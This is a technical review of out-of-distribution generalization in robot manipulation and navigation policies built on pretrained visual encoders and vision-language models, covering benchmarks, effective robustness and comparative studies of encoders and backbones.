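# Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Robot Policies Built on Large Pretrained Models

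## How a pretrained model becomes a robot policy, and how generalization is measured

Robot manipulation means handling objects, such as picking up a cup, opening a drawer or folding a shirt. Researchers teaching these skills by example used to train a separate controller for each robot and task. Since about 2023, many have instead taken a large neural network already trained on images and text from the web and trained it further on robot recordings. The web has pictures of nearly every kind of object and room, while robot recordings, which a person has to make by steering a machine, show few of either. If the breadth of the web data carried over, a robot could handle kitchens and dishes that appear in none of its recordings.

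A pretrained model's ability to generalize may not carry over to a robot policy built on it. Even if a network correctly labels a photograph of an unfamiliar cup, a robot using that network may be unable to lift the cup, or may reach for the bowl beside it when asked for the cup. Labeling, lifting and choosing the unfamiliar cup all involve *out-of-distribution* (OOD) generalization, which means performance in conditions that differ in some stated respect from the training data.

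### From camera image to motor command

A *policy* is the learned function that chooses the robot's next movements. Its input at time *t* is an observation $o_t$ made up of camera images $I_t$, an instruction in words $\ell_t$, and the state of the robot's own body $q_t$, such as its joint angles. Its output is a short run of future actions, an *action chunk*:

$$\pi(A_t \mid o_t), \qquad o_t = [I_t, \ell_t, q_t], \qquad A_t = [a_t, a_{t+1}, \dots, a_{t+H-1}]$$

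*Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, describes the notation as standard (Kadam and Parsa, 2026). Predicting *H* actions at once reduces compounding error, in which small mistakes put the robot in situations that lead to larger ones. In π0, a policy from Physical Intelligence, *H* is 50 and the observation includes two or three camera images (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024, *π0*).

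Most of these policies learn by *behavior cloning*. A person steers the robot through a task, usually by remote control, and each recording is a *demonstration*. Training then adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ so that the recorded actions become as probable as possible given the recorded observations:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(A_i \mid o_i)$$

The training loss is summed only over recorded situations, so two policies can reach the same loss and still behave quite differently in front of a cup that appears in no demonstration. Their behavior there depends on everything else that shaped the network, most of all its starting weights, which is why pretraining could matter. The loss also measures how closely the policy matches a person's movements, not whether the robot succeeds. A gripper that closes a centimeter too early misses the cup but adds little to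 the loss.

### Two ways to use pretraining

The lighter method freezes the weights of a pretrained visual encoder, a network that turns an image into numerical features. Only a small network on top, the *action head*, learns from the demonstrations how to turn those features into motor commands. *From Intention to Execution* (Fang, Zhang et al., 2025) describes a related but larger design, in which one pretrained encoder handles the images, another handles the text, and a policy learns to act on the features of both. The paper places Octo, an open policy with at most 93 million parameters, in this family. Because the two encoders are trained separately, the policy has to learn much of the link between words and things in the scene from the robot data.

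The heavier method takes a whole vision-language model (VLM), which outputs text when given images and text, and trains it further until it outputs robot actions. The first such *vision-language-action model* (VLA) was RT-2, from 2023. OpenVLA, which has 7 billion parameters, is an open VLM trained further on about a million recorded episodes from Open X-Embodiment, a pool of data from 22 types of robot. For π0, Black and colleagues started from PaliGemma, a VLM with 3 billion parameters, and added an *action expert*, a separate set of transformer weights with 300 million parameters that handles body state and actions. They pretrained the combined model on about 10,000 hours of their own recordings together with Open X-Embodiment. Both VLAs started robot training from a VLM that already linked words to images. Fang and colleagues note that such models still need fine-tuning on demonstrations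 from the target setup before they are useful in practice, so a typical VLA is trained on web data, then a large robot dataset, then a small one.

Action heads differ in how they represent a movement. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025) compared three kinds on the same base model, OpenVLA.

The original OpenVLA head outputs actions as *tokens*, the discrete symbols that language models process. Each action consists of seven tokens, with three for position, three for orientation and one for the gripper. Each token represents one of 256 equal bins, and the training loss is the cross-entropy used for language models, with the formula above applied to each token. This requires no change to the VLM, but the model produces the tokens one after another and takes a third of a second per action on a data-center GPU. A chunk of eight actions would take 56 passes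 through the network.

A *regression* head outputs the action values directly, and training minimizes their average absolute difference from the recorded action (the L1 loss). It gives a single answer for each observation, which is awkward when demonstrators sometimes passed an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right. *Diffusion* heads can represent both routes. They learn to remove noise from a randomly corrupted action, and at run time they start from pure noise and remove it gradually, over 50 steps in the version that Kim and colleagues tested.

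*Flow matching*, the variant in π0, needs fewer steps. Training mixes a recorded chunk $A$ with random noise $\epsilon$ in proportion $\tau$, giving $A^\tau = \tau A + (1-\tau)\epsilon$, and the network $v_\theta$ learns to predict the direction from the noise to the recorded chunk:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert v_\theta(A^\tau, o) - (A - \epsilon) \rVert^2$$

Black and colleagues print the difference with the opposite sign, but their rule for generating actions starts at the noise and adds the prediction, which requires the sign used here. At run time, the policy turns noise into a chunk of actions by taking ten steps of size 0.1 along the predicted direction.

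Kim and colleagues found that regression and diffusion heads reached similar success rates, but regression trained and ran faster. Their full recipe, which also generates the whole action chunk in one pass, raised OpenVLA's average success rate in the LIBERO simulator from 76.5% to 97.1%. These tests stay close to the training data, so they measure how well each head reproduces the demonstrations but not how well it works in unfamiliar conditions.

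### What can differ, and where researchers test it

Out-of-distribution conditions can differ from the training data in very different ways. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) starts from a base task, such as "put carrot on plate", and changes one thing at a time. A change is visual if it alters the starting images, semantic if it alters the instruction, and behavioral if an expert would have to move differently. One change can fall into several of these categories, which the paper divides into 22 finer axes. The table classifies common kinds of shift by the same criteria.

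| Shift | Example | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | another sink color, extra objects nearby, dimmer light | images |
| Object | a zucchini in place of the carrot | images, instruction, motion |
| Instruction | "put the orange object on the plate" | instruction |
| Position | the carrot lies somewhere else | images, motion |
| Camera | the camera looks from another angle | images |
| Room | another kitchen | images, and motion if, say, the counter is higher |
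| Task | "rotate bottle" after training on "pick bottle" | instruction, motion |

A new room is really a bundle of smaller shifts, and Gao and colleagues have no single axis for it.

Most of the evidence on these shifts comes from a handful of datasets and simulators:

- BridgeV2 (in full, BridgeData V2) holds about 60,000 demonstrations of household tasks on a real, low-cost robot arm.
- DROID holds about 75,000 demonstrations on a different real arm, which several institutions recorded in many everyday settings with the same equipment.
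- SimplerEnv simulates two real robot setups, including the one in BridgeV2, closely enough that policy scores in simulation correlate strongly with scores on the physical robots.
- LIBERO simulates a single arm and has four suites of ten tasks each, in which layouts, objects, goals or the length of the task vary.
- CALVIN simulates long chains of instructed tasks in four environments. In its best-known test a policy trains in three of them and then has to work in the fourth.

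Each LIBERO suite comes with demonstrations of its own ten tasks, and most users, including Kim and colleagues, fine-tune on a suite before testing on it. Used this way, LIBERO-Object does not test unfamiliar objects, despite its name. Kadam and Parsa report that several models score between 97% and 99% on LIBERO, some without any robot pretraining, and conclude that the benchmark can no longer show what large-scale pretraining adds. LIBERO-Plus extends the benchmark by varying seven factors: camera viewpoint, the robot's starting pose, language, lighting, background, sensor noise and object layout. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (2026) notes that the effects of such changes need not combine in any simple way, so testing a moved camera and dimmer lighting separately may not predict how a policy performs under both.

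Success on one kind of shift is also weak evidence of success on others. Gao and colleagues trained three VLAs on BridgeV2 and on demonstrations of four base tasks from the test scene, then tested them on a physical robot. Each model attempted the four tasks and 55 altered versions five times, for 885 trials in total. The policies handled purely visual changes best, except for a moved camera, and were mostly weak on changed instructions, even though all of them contained a language model. The average correlation in performance across models was 0.84 between visual axes, −0.07 between semantic axes and 0.02 between axes from different categories. These correlations are rough because they come from only three models, but the single "OOD score" in many papers, an average over all axes, seems to combine largely unrelated abilities.

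### Unseen in which data?

A soda can may appear in many web photographs but in none of the BridgeV2 recordings, so calling an object "unseen" is incomplete without naming the dataset it is missing from. Objects that appear only in the web data are the relevant ones for testing whether web pretraining helps robots.

Fang and colleagues went through all the objects in BridgeV2 and added household items and industrial tools that never occur there to their simulated tests. They could not do the same for the robot data behind π0, because much of it is proprietary. In their work, "unseen" therefore means unseen in the fine-tuning data. They argue that someone who fine-tunes a policy on her own recordings wants to know whether it will handle objects beyond them. This definition is reasonable for deployment, but it makes generalization harder to explain. If π0 picks up a can that is absent from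 the fine-tuning data, it may have learned to do so from web photographs or from another robot's recordings of cans. They partly address this problem by also training a version of π0 from the same VLM with BridgeV2 as its only robot data.

Web data is even harder to check. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) points out that OpenAI never released the training data of CLIP, a model that learned to match web images with their captions, so outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's own analysis of how far that data overlaps with the test images. Even if the data were public, it would be unclear whether a red mug counts as new when the data contains ten thousand blue ones. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) notes that operators of policies built on large pretrained models often cannot tell whether the current situation lies inside the training distribution, or whether there is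 enough data near it to support reliable behavior. Robot researchers therefore mostly settle for "unseen in the robot data", often counting only the last, small portion of that data.

### Scores and what to compare them with

Policies are usually scored by their success rate over many *rollouts*, each one attempt at the task from start to finish. Fang and colleagues also record whether the gripper grasps the right object and whether it ever comes within a small radius of that object. The share of rollouts that meet the second condition is the *intention rate*. This measure is lenient because it counts a gripper that merely passes by the object, but it distinguishes a policy that goes to the wrong cup from one that goes to the right cup and mishandles it.

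Many papers summarize generalization in one number by subtracting OOD success from in-distribution success, including *Dynin-Robotics* (2026), which presents a new VLA. This gap can be misleading because a policy that rarely succeeds in distribution can only drop by a small amount. In a real-robot comparison over four tasks, *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) found that π0 succeeded about 72% of the time under familiar conditions and lost roughly 5% when objects moved. OpenVLA succeeded around 13% of the time under familiar conditions and 6–7% under shift. The gap alone makes the two look about equally robust, although π0 succeeded far more often.

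*Effective robustness* corrects for this. It is the OOD score minus the score that a policy's in-distribution performance would lead one to expect:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{score}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{score}_{\mathrm{ID}}(f)\big)$$

Here $\beta(x)$ is the typical OOD score of ordinary policies whose in-distribution score is $x$. Researchers estimate it by testing a collection of ordinary policies in both conditions and fitting a line through the results, usually after converting success rates to log-odds. Suppose, for illustration, that ordinary policies' odds of success fall to a third when the objects are new. A policy that succeeds 75% of the time on familiar objects has odds of 3 to 1, so one expects odds of 1 to 1, or 50% success, on new ones.

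| Invented policy | Familiar objects | New objects | Gap | Expected on new objects | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 60% | 15 | 50% | +10 |
| B | 90% | 72% | 18 | 75% | −3 |
| C | 50% | 30% | 20 | 25% | +5 |

Policy B has the highest success rate on new objects and a smaller gap between familiar and new objects than C, but it does slightly worse on new objects than its success on familiar ones predicts. C has the widest gap but does better than predicted. It is still a poor choice because it fails seven times in ten. Effective robustness shows whether something besides general competence is helping, but the plain OOD score is what matters to a user.

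The measure comes from image classification. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 models and found that accuracy on the standard ImageNet photographs predicted accuracy on newly collected ones almost perfectly. The main exceptions were some models trained on larger and more diverse data. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reported that CLIP, without training on ImageNet, shrank the robustness gap by up to 75%, and that the benefit almost disappeared after full supervised training on ImageNet.

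Robot researchers can seldom compute effective robustness properly. Taori and colleagues fitted their baseline to 78 ordinary models, while Gao and colleagues, in an unusually large physical test, had three VLAs and some variants. A line fitted to so few points is unreliable, and researchers must still decide which policies count as ordinary. Robot scores are also noisy. *ManipScope* (2026) runs 100 trials per task and reports a 95% interval with each success rate. For 60 successes in 100, that interval runs from about 50% to 69%, which barely separates policy A from its expected 50%. For 12 successes in 20, it would run from 39% to 78%. Results also vary between training runs. *Effective Tuning Strategies for Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2024) trained one model ten times. Its success rate averaged 31.2%, but taking the worst run on each task gave 18.8% and taking the best gave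 49.2%. A ten-point difference between two policies, each trained once, is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

### Three candidate explanations

When a policy does generalize, the ability could come from three main sources. Web pretraining teaches the model the names and appearance of a vast range of objects, but web data contains no motor commands. Diverse robot data is the only source that shows which movements work, and on how many objects and in how many rooms. Video pretraining teaches how scenes change over time. World-action models, which predict future frames together with actions, start from pretrained video models. Kadam and Parsa describe them as stronger than VLAs on physical dynamics but weaker on language.

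These ingredients usually occur together. In the same real-robot comparison, ACT, a small policy without a VLM, succeeded 48% of the time under familiar conditions and 5% with unseen objects, while π0's success rate fell only about 13% from 72%. But π0 has both a web-trained VLM and thousands of hours of varied robot recordings, and ACT has neither, so the result doesn't show whether the VLM or the robot data explains the difference. Separating the two requires experiments that change the backbone while keeping the robot data fixed, or the reverse.

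## Pretrained visual features under changed lighting, textures and clutter

The cleanest way to compare pretrained visual encoders is to freeze each one and train a small action head on its features, using the same robot demonstrations every time. A difference in success then comes from the encoder. The policies in these experiments usually take no instructions, and the shifts mostly change how the scene looks, for example through a moved lamp, a new table surface or a few extra objects. The correct movement stays the same, so the policy only has to ignore the change.

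### Why researchers turned to human video

*R3M* (Nair et al., 2022) argued that robotics had not yet found its equivalent of ImageNet. Robot recordings covered at most a handful of environments, and web photographs tend to show one object with nobody acting on it. Videos of people cooking or folding clothes show hands moving several objects in ordinary rooms. Nair and colleagues therefore trained their encoder on Ego4D, which contains more than 3,500 hours of video from over 70 locations, with written descriptions of what each person is doing. Human hands look different from grippers, but they pointed out that similar mismatches had not prevented pretrained features from transferring in computer vision and language processing.

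Their training objective has three parts. One compares frames by time. Take three frames from the same video in order, with features $z_i$, $z_j$ and $z_k$, and a frame from a different video with features $z'$. If $S$ is the negative distance between two sets of features, the loss is

$$L_{\text{time}} = -\log \frac{e^{S(z_i, z_j)}}{e^{S(z_i, z_j)} + e^{S(z_i, z_k)} + e^{S(z_i, z')}}$$

The loss falls when frames close together in time have similar features and frames further apart do not, so the features have to encode what changes during a video, such as how far a drawer is open. A second network scores whether the change between two frames matches the written description, which encourages the encoder to represent the objects that the description names. A penalty on the size of the features pushes the encoder to drop irrelevant detail such as the background.

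On 12 simulated tasks, policies using frozen R3M features succeeded over 20% more often than policies trained from scratch, and over 10% more often than policies using CLIP or MoCo, an encoder trained on ImageNet without labels. In a cluttered apartment, a real arm using R3M learned tasks such as folding a towel from 20 demonstrations. Its average success rate was above 50%, nearly double the rate with CLIP.

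Two other encoders, MVP and VIP, relied on similar data. MVP is a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into square patches and processes them together. It learned by filling in hidden parts of video frames and ImageNet photographs, a method called masked autoencoding. VIP was trained on Ego4D with an objective borrowed from reinforcement learning, in which the features implicitly estimate how valuable a situation is for reaching a goal. Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2023) observed in *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?* that such encoders had been evaluated in scenes very similar to those in which the policies had trained. Although the scenes were new to the encoders, the results therefore showed only that human video made learning more efficient, not that it made policies robust.

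### Fifteen encoders under the same shifts

Burns and colleagues compared 15 frozen encoders. Four (R3M, VIP and two versions of MVP) were built for manipulation or control. Nine were trained on ImageNet, with or without labels, and the other two, CLIP and DINOv2, were trained on far larger image collections. They tested the encoders on ten tasks from two simulators. In FrankaKitchen, the robot opened a microwave, slid one cabinet door, pulled another, turned a knob and switched on a light. In Meta-World, it fitted a ring onto a peg, moved an object between bins, pushed a button, opened a drawer and hammered a nail.

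A two-layer network learned each task by behavior cloning from ten demonstrations. Across all tasks, two camera angles and three random seeds gave 60 policies per encoder, or 900 in total. Each policy then ran, without further training, in its training scene and in ten altered versions of it. The runs in altered scenes account for the paper's 9,000 evaluations. The alterations changed the lighting or the textures of objects and surroundings, or added one, three or nine household objects as distractors.

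In the training scenes, the encoders built for manipulation did well, and R3M and VIP comfortably beat the ImageNet encoders. R3M had some advantage because Burns and colleagues reused its demonstrations and training procedure. Under shift, the lead disappeared. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet without labels, using DINO, outperformed R3M, MVP and VIP under every kind of shift except distractors in Meta-World. A transformer trained on ordinary ImageNet labels also beat R3M and MVP in both simulators. Among all 15 encoders, the best one built for manipulation ranked seventh.

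Neither the amount nor the apparent relevance of the data explains this. R3M and VIP were trained on 4.3 million frames from Ego4D, compared with 1.2 million photographs in ImageNet, and Ego4D's kitchens look more like a robot's workplace. DINOv2, whose training collection had 142 million images, did worse than the original DINO both in the training scenes and under shift, although the test used a small version distilled from a much larger model. Burns and colleagues favor *augmentation*, the random alteration of images during pretraining, as an explanation. DINO and MoCo learned to give matching features to copies of a photograph that differed in color, sharpness and cropping. R3M and VIP used only random crops, and no augmentation was listed for MVP. Learning to match recolored copies may help an encoder ignore changes in lighting. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't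 isolate the effect of augmentation, because the encoders also differ in data, loss and architecture.

Three pairs of encoders share data, training method and approximate size, so comparing the encoders within each pair isolates the effect of architecture. The vision transformer was much more robust than the ResNet, an older convolutional design, in two pairs and about equally robust in the third.

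### Scoring an encoder by what it attends to

Burns and colleagues then looked for a property that would predict robustness before anyone trained a policy. The best predictor they found measures how well a vision transformer separates objects from their background, although nobody trained it to do so. They compute it in four steps:

1. They give the encoder a photograph from PASCAL VOC, a standard collection in which people have marked the pixels belonging to each object.
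2. In the last layer, the transformer has a summary token, which collects information from all the patches. Several *attention heads* assign each patch a weight that determines how much it contributes. Burns and colleagues average these weights over the heads.
3. They enlarge the resulting coarse map to the size of the photograph and convert it into a mask of the pixels that count as object.
4. They compare this mask $A$ with the human marking $B$ by dividing their overlap by their combined area, and average over the photographs:

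$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The *Jaccard index* is the area shared by the mask and the object divided by their combined area. If the mask covers 400 pixels, the object covers 500 and they share 300, the combined area is 600 and the score is 0.5. A perfect match gives 1. The calculation needs no robot data or further training.

Among the vision transformers, a higher score went with higher success under shift, both in rank order and in a fitted line. The three rival predictors did worse:

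- ImageNet accuracy, from a simple classifier on the frozen features, predicted robustness poorly.
- Shape bias, the tendency to classify by outline rather than texture when the two conflict, showed little relation to robustness in transformers. It looked promising for ResNets, but only three ResNets had the classifiers that this measurement requires.
- Success in the training scenes was positively related to success under shift, with large exceptions. The smaller MVP version fell from 39.9% to 6.6%.

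The difference is probably due to what each number measures. High ImageNet accuracy shows that the features contain the identity of the main object, but they may also contain the tabletop pattern. Training on ten demonstrations in one scene doesn't teach a policy to ignore that pattern, and the policy's input changes when the pattern does. If the summary token draws mostly on objects, the table contributes little to it. One of the paper's illustrations shows MVP's attention shifting to a box of sugar irrelevant to the task.

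Burns and colleagues found that the transformers with the highest segmentation scores kept the highest success rates as the number of distractors grew, even though good segmentation might also make a distractor, such as a box of sugar, more prominent. They do not explain how the policy tells the relevant object from the distractors.

The correlation rests on ten transformers, and the comparison with other measures is somewhat uneven. Both MVP versions lacked the classifiers needed to measure ImageNet accuracy and shape bias, so those two measures, unlike the Jaccard score, were not tested on the smaller MVP, whose performance collapsed. The Jaccard score is still useful for shortlisting encoders, but the evidence that it beats the alternatives is weaker than the evidence that it works.

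Burns and colleagues compared two encoders of the same size on ALOHA, a two-armed physical robot: MVP and a MoCo transformer with a high segmentation score. With each encoder, they trained an ACT policy on 50 demonstrations of picking up a screwdriver, then tested it with the screwdriver in a different position and the light coming from a different direction. The policy with MoCo succeeded in four of ten rollouts and the one with MVP in none. MVP's policy failed to locate the screwdriver, while MoCo's found it reliably but often gripped it at the wrong point. If the encoders were equally good, a gap this large would still occur about one time in twelve. The pretrained weights also seem to have been fine-tuned, so this was probably not a test of frozen features. The failures are more informative than the success rates, because they show that better visual features helped the robot find the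 object but did not solve the grasp.

### What a weak predictor does to effective robustness

Effective robustness is only informative if in-distribution scores predict OOD scores well, as they do for ImageNet classifiers. The relation is much looser for robot policies. For example, the smaller MVP version's odds of success dropped to roughly a ninth, while other encoders with similar training scores lost much less. A line fitted to such scattered points gives an uncertain expected score, so an encoder's effective robustness depends heavily on which other encoders were included in the fit.

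Choosing a baseline is also harder, because all 15 encoders that Burns and colleagues compared used outside data, so none can represent an ordinary model trained without it. One could fit the line to policies trained from scratch, but with ten demonstrations their results would mostly reflect how hard it is to learn vision from so little data.

Robot researchers can still compute the measure if they give an interval for the expected score. They cannot choose an encoder for unfamiliar scenes by comparing success rates in familiar ones.

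### Reading the right part of the image

Later imitation-learning studies confirmed that frozen features are fragile, and some traced part of the problem to how the policy uses them. In *When Pre-trained Visual Representations Fall Short*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2025) trained policies on 14 frozen encoders for ten Meta-World tasks, with 25 demonstrations per task. They then changed the lighting and gave the tabletop one of 30 textures, some brightly patterned.

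Policies usually receive one summary of the whole image, either a transformer's summary token or an average over a ResNet's feature maps. Tsagkas and colleagues added a small trainable layer that weighs the features of individual patches and passes their weighted combination to the policy. The layer learns from the demonstrations alone, while the encoder stays frozen. Average success in the training scenes rose only from 63.1% to 66.4%, but some tasks improved up to threefold when the scenes looked different. A deeper policy network with the same number of extra parameters did not match these gains, so they came from selecting patches rather than from added capacity.

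The improvement was largest for encoders whose training included reconstructing hidden parts of images, as MVP's did. CLIP and one plain vision transformer gained nothing, which Tsagkas and colleagues attribute to training objectives that concern the image as a whole. Their result refines the segmentation finding. A low Jaccard score means the encoder's own summary mixes objects with background, but individual patches may still hold clean information that a policy can learn to pick out.

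*Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features* (2026) tested seven pretrained encoders in Meta-World with distractors, new textures and new lighting. When an encoder offered both patch-level features and a single global feature, the patch-level features did better in both familiar and unfamiliar scenes. *Robots Pre-train Robots* (2024) compared frozen encoders on 20 simulated tasks and linked higher success to features that capture the robot's gripper and the objects in the task.

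Tsagkas and colleagues also found a weakness unrelated to distribution shift. Only a few pixels change as a gripper descends to a block and rises again, so the frozen features are nearly identical even though the required actions are opposite. Success rose on most tasks when the policy also received a signal for how far along the rollout was. R3M improved considerably with this signal too, even though its time-based loss was meant to capture this progress. Encoders trained on video did no better than those trained on still images.

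Data from robots or about actions might still produce better features than photographs or human video. *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control* (2026) trained an encoder on images paired with actions and tested it on three tasks with an extra bulb that cast shadows, with dimmed light, and with a red book and a toy tower in the workspace. The encoder had the highest success rate under every change. Its creators ran the comparison, so it needs independent replication, but it suggests that the focus on manipulation was not itself the problem with R3M and MVP.

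*Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization* (2024) tested whether a physical robot's policy could handle new combinations of visual and physical factors, such as object type, object position, table texture and table height. Policies on frozen R3M moved jerkily and performed poorly, and those on frozen VC-1, another masked-autoencoding encoder, never completed the task. Training the whole network together, with earlier robot data added, worked better. Burns and colleagues, by contrast, found that encoders not designed for manipulation kept their advantage after fine-tuning in FrankaKitchen. Fine-tuning may therefore raise success without changing which pretrained weights are the better starting point.

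### Reinforcement learning with pretrained encoders

In reinforcement learning, the policy learns by trial and error from a reward instead of from demonstrations. An early large study, *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of Reinforcement Learning* (2021), trained 240 encoders on images of a simulated robot and 11,520 policies on top of them. According to *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023), which includes that study, many of the policies were surprisingly robust, some even on the real robot. Performance on a simple prediction task using the frozen features, tested under the same kinds of shift, reliably predicted which policies would generalize. This agrees with Burns and colleagues that an encoder can be chosen in advance with little computation, although the test here was itself out of distribution.

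*The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that model-based agents usually learned at least as fast with visual encoders trained from scratch as with frozen pretrained ones. Such agents learn to predict the results of their actions and plan with those predictions. The study tested two of them on ten simulated control, manipulation and navigation tasks, with pretrained encoders including CLIP, R3M, VIP, DINOv2 and VC-1. On average, the agents with encoders trained from scratch also did better with colors, shapes and object arrangements that had not occurred in training.

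This study's design favors learning from scratch more than Burns and colleagues' did. Its agents practiced for three to five million steps on 80% of the variations and were tested on the remaining 20%, so even a new encoder was trained on many colors and learned to ignore color. Burns and colleagues trained their policies on ten demonstrations that all had the same appearance. The study attributes its result to reward prediction. Agents that predicted rewards badly also performed badly (a correlation of −0.66), while errors in predicting the next state were much more weakly correlated with performance (−0.22). Pretraining on images involves no reward signal, so the features may lack information the agent needs to judge its situation. *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defends pretrained encoders for the same kind of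 agent, so the question remains contested.

The 2024 study partly agrees with Burns and colleagues about what makes a good encoder. Vision transformers generalized well, but two CLIP transformers did no better than a CLIP ResNet, and the study concluded that diverse pretraining data might matter more than architecture. Training with language did not seem necessary. Burns and colleagues, however, had found that larger and more varied data did not reliably help.

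### CLIP in simulated navigation

A navigating robot does not handle objects, so difficulties with grasping cannot hide the effect of better vision. *Simple but Effective* (2021) replaced the small visual network in existing navigation agents with a frozen CLIP ResNet. The resulting agent, EmbCLIP, set records on several simulated benchmarks, including one where the agent must find a named object such as a fridge.

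In *Language-Based Augmentation to Address Shortcut Learning in Object-Goal Navigation*, Hoftijzer, Burghouts and Spreeuwers (2024) deliberately gave EmbCLIP a shortcut by training it in 20 houses that all had red kitchens, green bedrooms and blue living rooms. In new layouts with the same colors, EmbCLIP found the target 68% of the time. When they changed only the wall color of the target's room, success fell to 30%. EmbCLIP did worst when another room had the learned color. It searched that room and gave up early, so it had learned to look for green walls when asked for a bed. CLIP can recognize a bed, but its features also encode wall color, which in the training houses was an equally good cue and visible from further away.

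Their remedy uses CLIP's link between images and words. They subtract the features of the phrase "red wall" from those of "blue wall" and add the difference to the agent's image features during training, which mimics a change in room color without altering the simulator. After the color change, success fell from 39% to 30% with this method and from 45% to 14% for the same agent without it. However, the first EmbCLIP, a variant that does better at finding a fixed list of objects, also scored 30% on the changed houses.

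In *Robust Scene Transfer for PointGoal Navigation via Privileged-Sensor–Guided Contrastive Learning* (2026), Zhalehmehrabi, Tezze and colleagues gave the robot a target position instead of an object to find. They trained a small network by reinforcement learning on several frozen encoders in one simulated photo studio. They tested it in scenes with other colors, then in seven new indoor and outdoor scenes with plain and with textured floors. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over five training runs.

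| Frozen encoder | Training scene | New plain colors | New scenes, plain floor | New scenes, textured floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ResNet) | 93 | 39 | 34 | 10 |
| CLIP (transformer) | 87 | 52 | 24 | 7 |
| Masked autoencoder | 93 | 37 | 18 | 7 |
| ResNet-50 | 87 | 44 | 25 | 5 |
| DINOv2 | 82 | 43 | 37 | 15 |
| Their own encoder | 84 | 83 | 78 | 49 |

DINOv2 had the lowest score in the training scene and the highest of the five standard encoders in the new scenes, so training success again did not predict which encoder was most robust. The runs varied widely, so the small differences between columns mean little. The transformer version of CLIP had no consistent advantage over the ResNet, unlike the transformers in Burns and colleagues' tests.

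Zhalehmehrabi and colleagues trained their own encoder with distance readings from a laser scanner, which the robot does not need afterwards. The training procedure uses the readings to identify images with similar obstacle layouts, and it pushes the features of such images apart less strongly, even when the scenes look different. Training the encoder and the policy in different environments contributed about ten percentage points, compared with about four from this weighting. Randomizing the scenery while the policy learned cut success from 63.6% to 54.3%. The randomized scenes contained only plain floors, and the researchers think the policy came to rely on floors having a constant color. On a physical robot, the policy reached its goal in 60% of indoor and 40% of outdoor attempts, but they made only ten attempts in all.

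## Whether a stronger vision-language model gives a better policy

VLA builders often switch to a newer VLM when one appears. If a VLM's competence carried over to control, the VLMs that best answer questions about images should also make the best policies. *VLM4VLA* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2026) tested this by turning nine VLMs into policies in the same way and training them on the same robot data.

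### One conversion for nine models

The conversion adds a single learnable token, the *action query*, after the camera image and the instruction. The VLM processes the whole sequence, and a small network turns the final features at the query's position into an action chunk:

$$A_t = \mathrm{MLP}\big(\mathrm{VLM}([I_t, \ell_t, \text{query}])\big)$$

These additions make up less than 1% of each policy's parameters, so differences in success should come mainly from the VLM. Zhang and colleagues trained all the weights with a regression loss on the arm's movement and a classification loss on the gripper. They avoided flow matching because π0's success rate varied by up to 20% when they reran it from identical starting scenes. Each policy received one 224×224-pixel camera image and no joint readings.

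They used the hardest version of each of three simulated benchmarks. On CALVIN, the policies attempted 1,000 sequences of five tasks in the held-out fourth scene, which differs from the other three mainly in its colors, and were scored on the average number of tasks completed per sequence. For SimplerEnv, they trained on the real BridgeV2 recordings and tested on four simulated tasks, with 24 rollouts each. The LIBERO suite has ten long tasks, with 50 rollouts each. For every policy, they reported the best result over several training checkpoints and several ways of executing the action chunk.

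| Backbone | Parameters (billions) | CALVIN (tasks out of 5) | SimplerEnv (%) | LIBERO, long tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KosMos-2 | 1.7 | 3.096 | 60.4 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 2.1 | 4.142 | 49.0 | 55.8 |
| PaliGemma | 2.9 | 3.506 | 55.3 | 44.2 |
| PaliGemma 2 | 3.0 | 3.406 | 57.3 | 46.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3.8 | 3.856 | 48.0 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 4.4 | 3.943 | 56.3 | 44.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.3 | 4.057 | 46.8 | 45.0 |
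| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.8 | 4.035 | 58.3 | 46.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 31.1 | 4.075 | 44.8 | 46.8 |

The simple conversion does not seem to hurt the policies' performance much. Zhang and colleagues also retrained π0, with its full action expert, under the same conditions, and it scored 3.509 on CALVIN. Its backbone, PaliGemma, scored 3.506 with the small head.

Pretraining itself made a large difference. Training three of the architectures from random weights reduced CALVIN scores to 1.1–1.8 tasks and SimplerEnv success to 14–18%. These networks have billions of parameters, so poor results from random weights are unsurprising, and we can't infer from them how a small policy designed to learn from scratch would do.

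### Question answering as a predictor

Zhang and colleagues compared each policy's success with its VLM's scores on question-answering benchmarks. The correlation was 0.839 on CALVIN, −0.358 on SimplerEnv and −0.194 on LIBERO. They conclude that a VLM's general ability poorly predicts how well the policy controls a robot.

The CALVIN correlation is interesting because CALVIN is the only one of the three with a held-out scene, but the correlation comes largely from the gap between the six Qwen models and the other three. For the Qwen models, the question-answering score is an average over 18 benchmarks. PaliGemma has results on only four and KosMos-2 on one, so Zhang and colleagues lowered their scores by hand. Within the Qwen3-VL family, the 2B model beat the 8B and 30B versions on CALVIN, although larger models in a family usually answer questions better.

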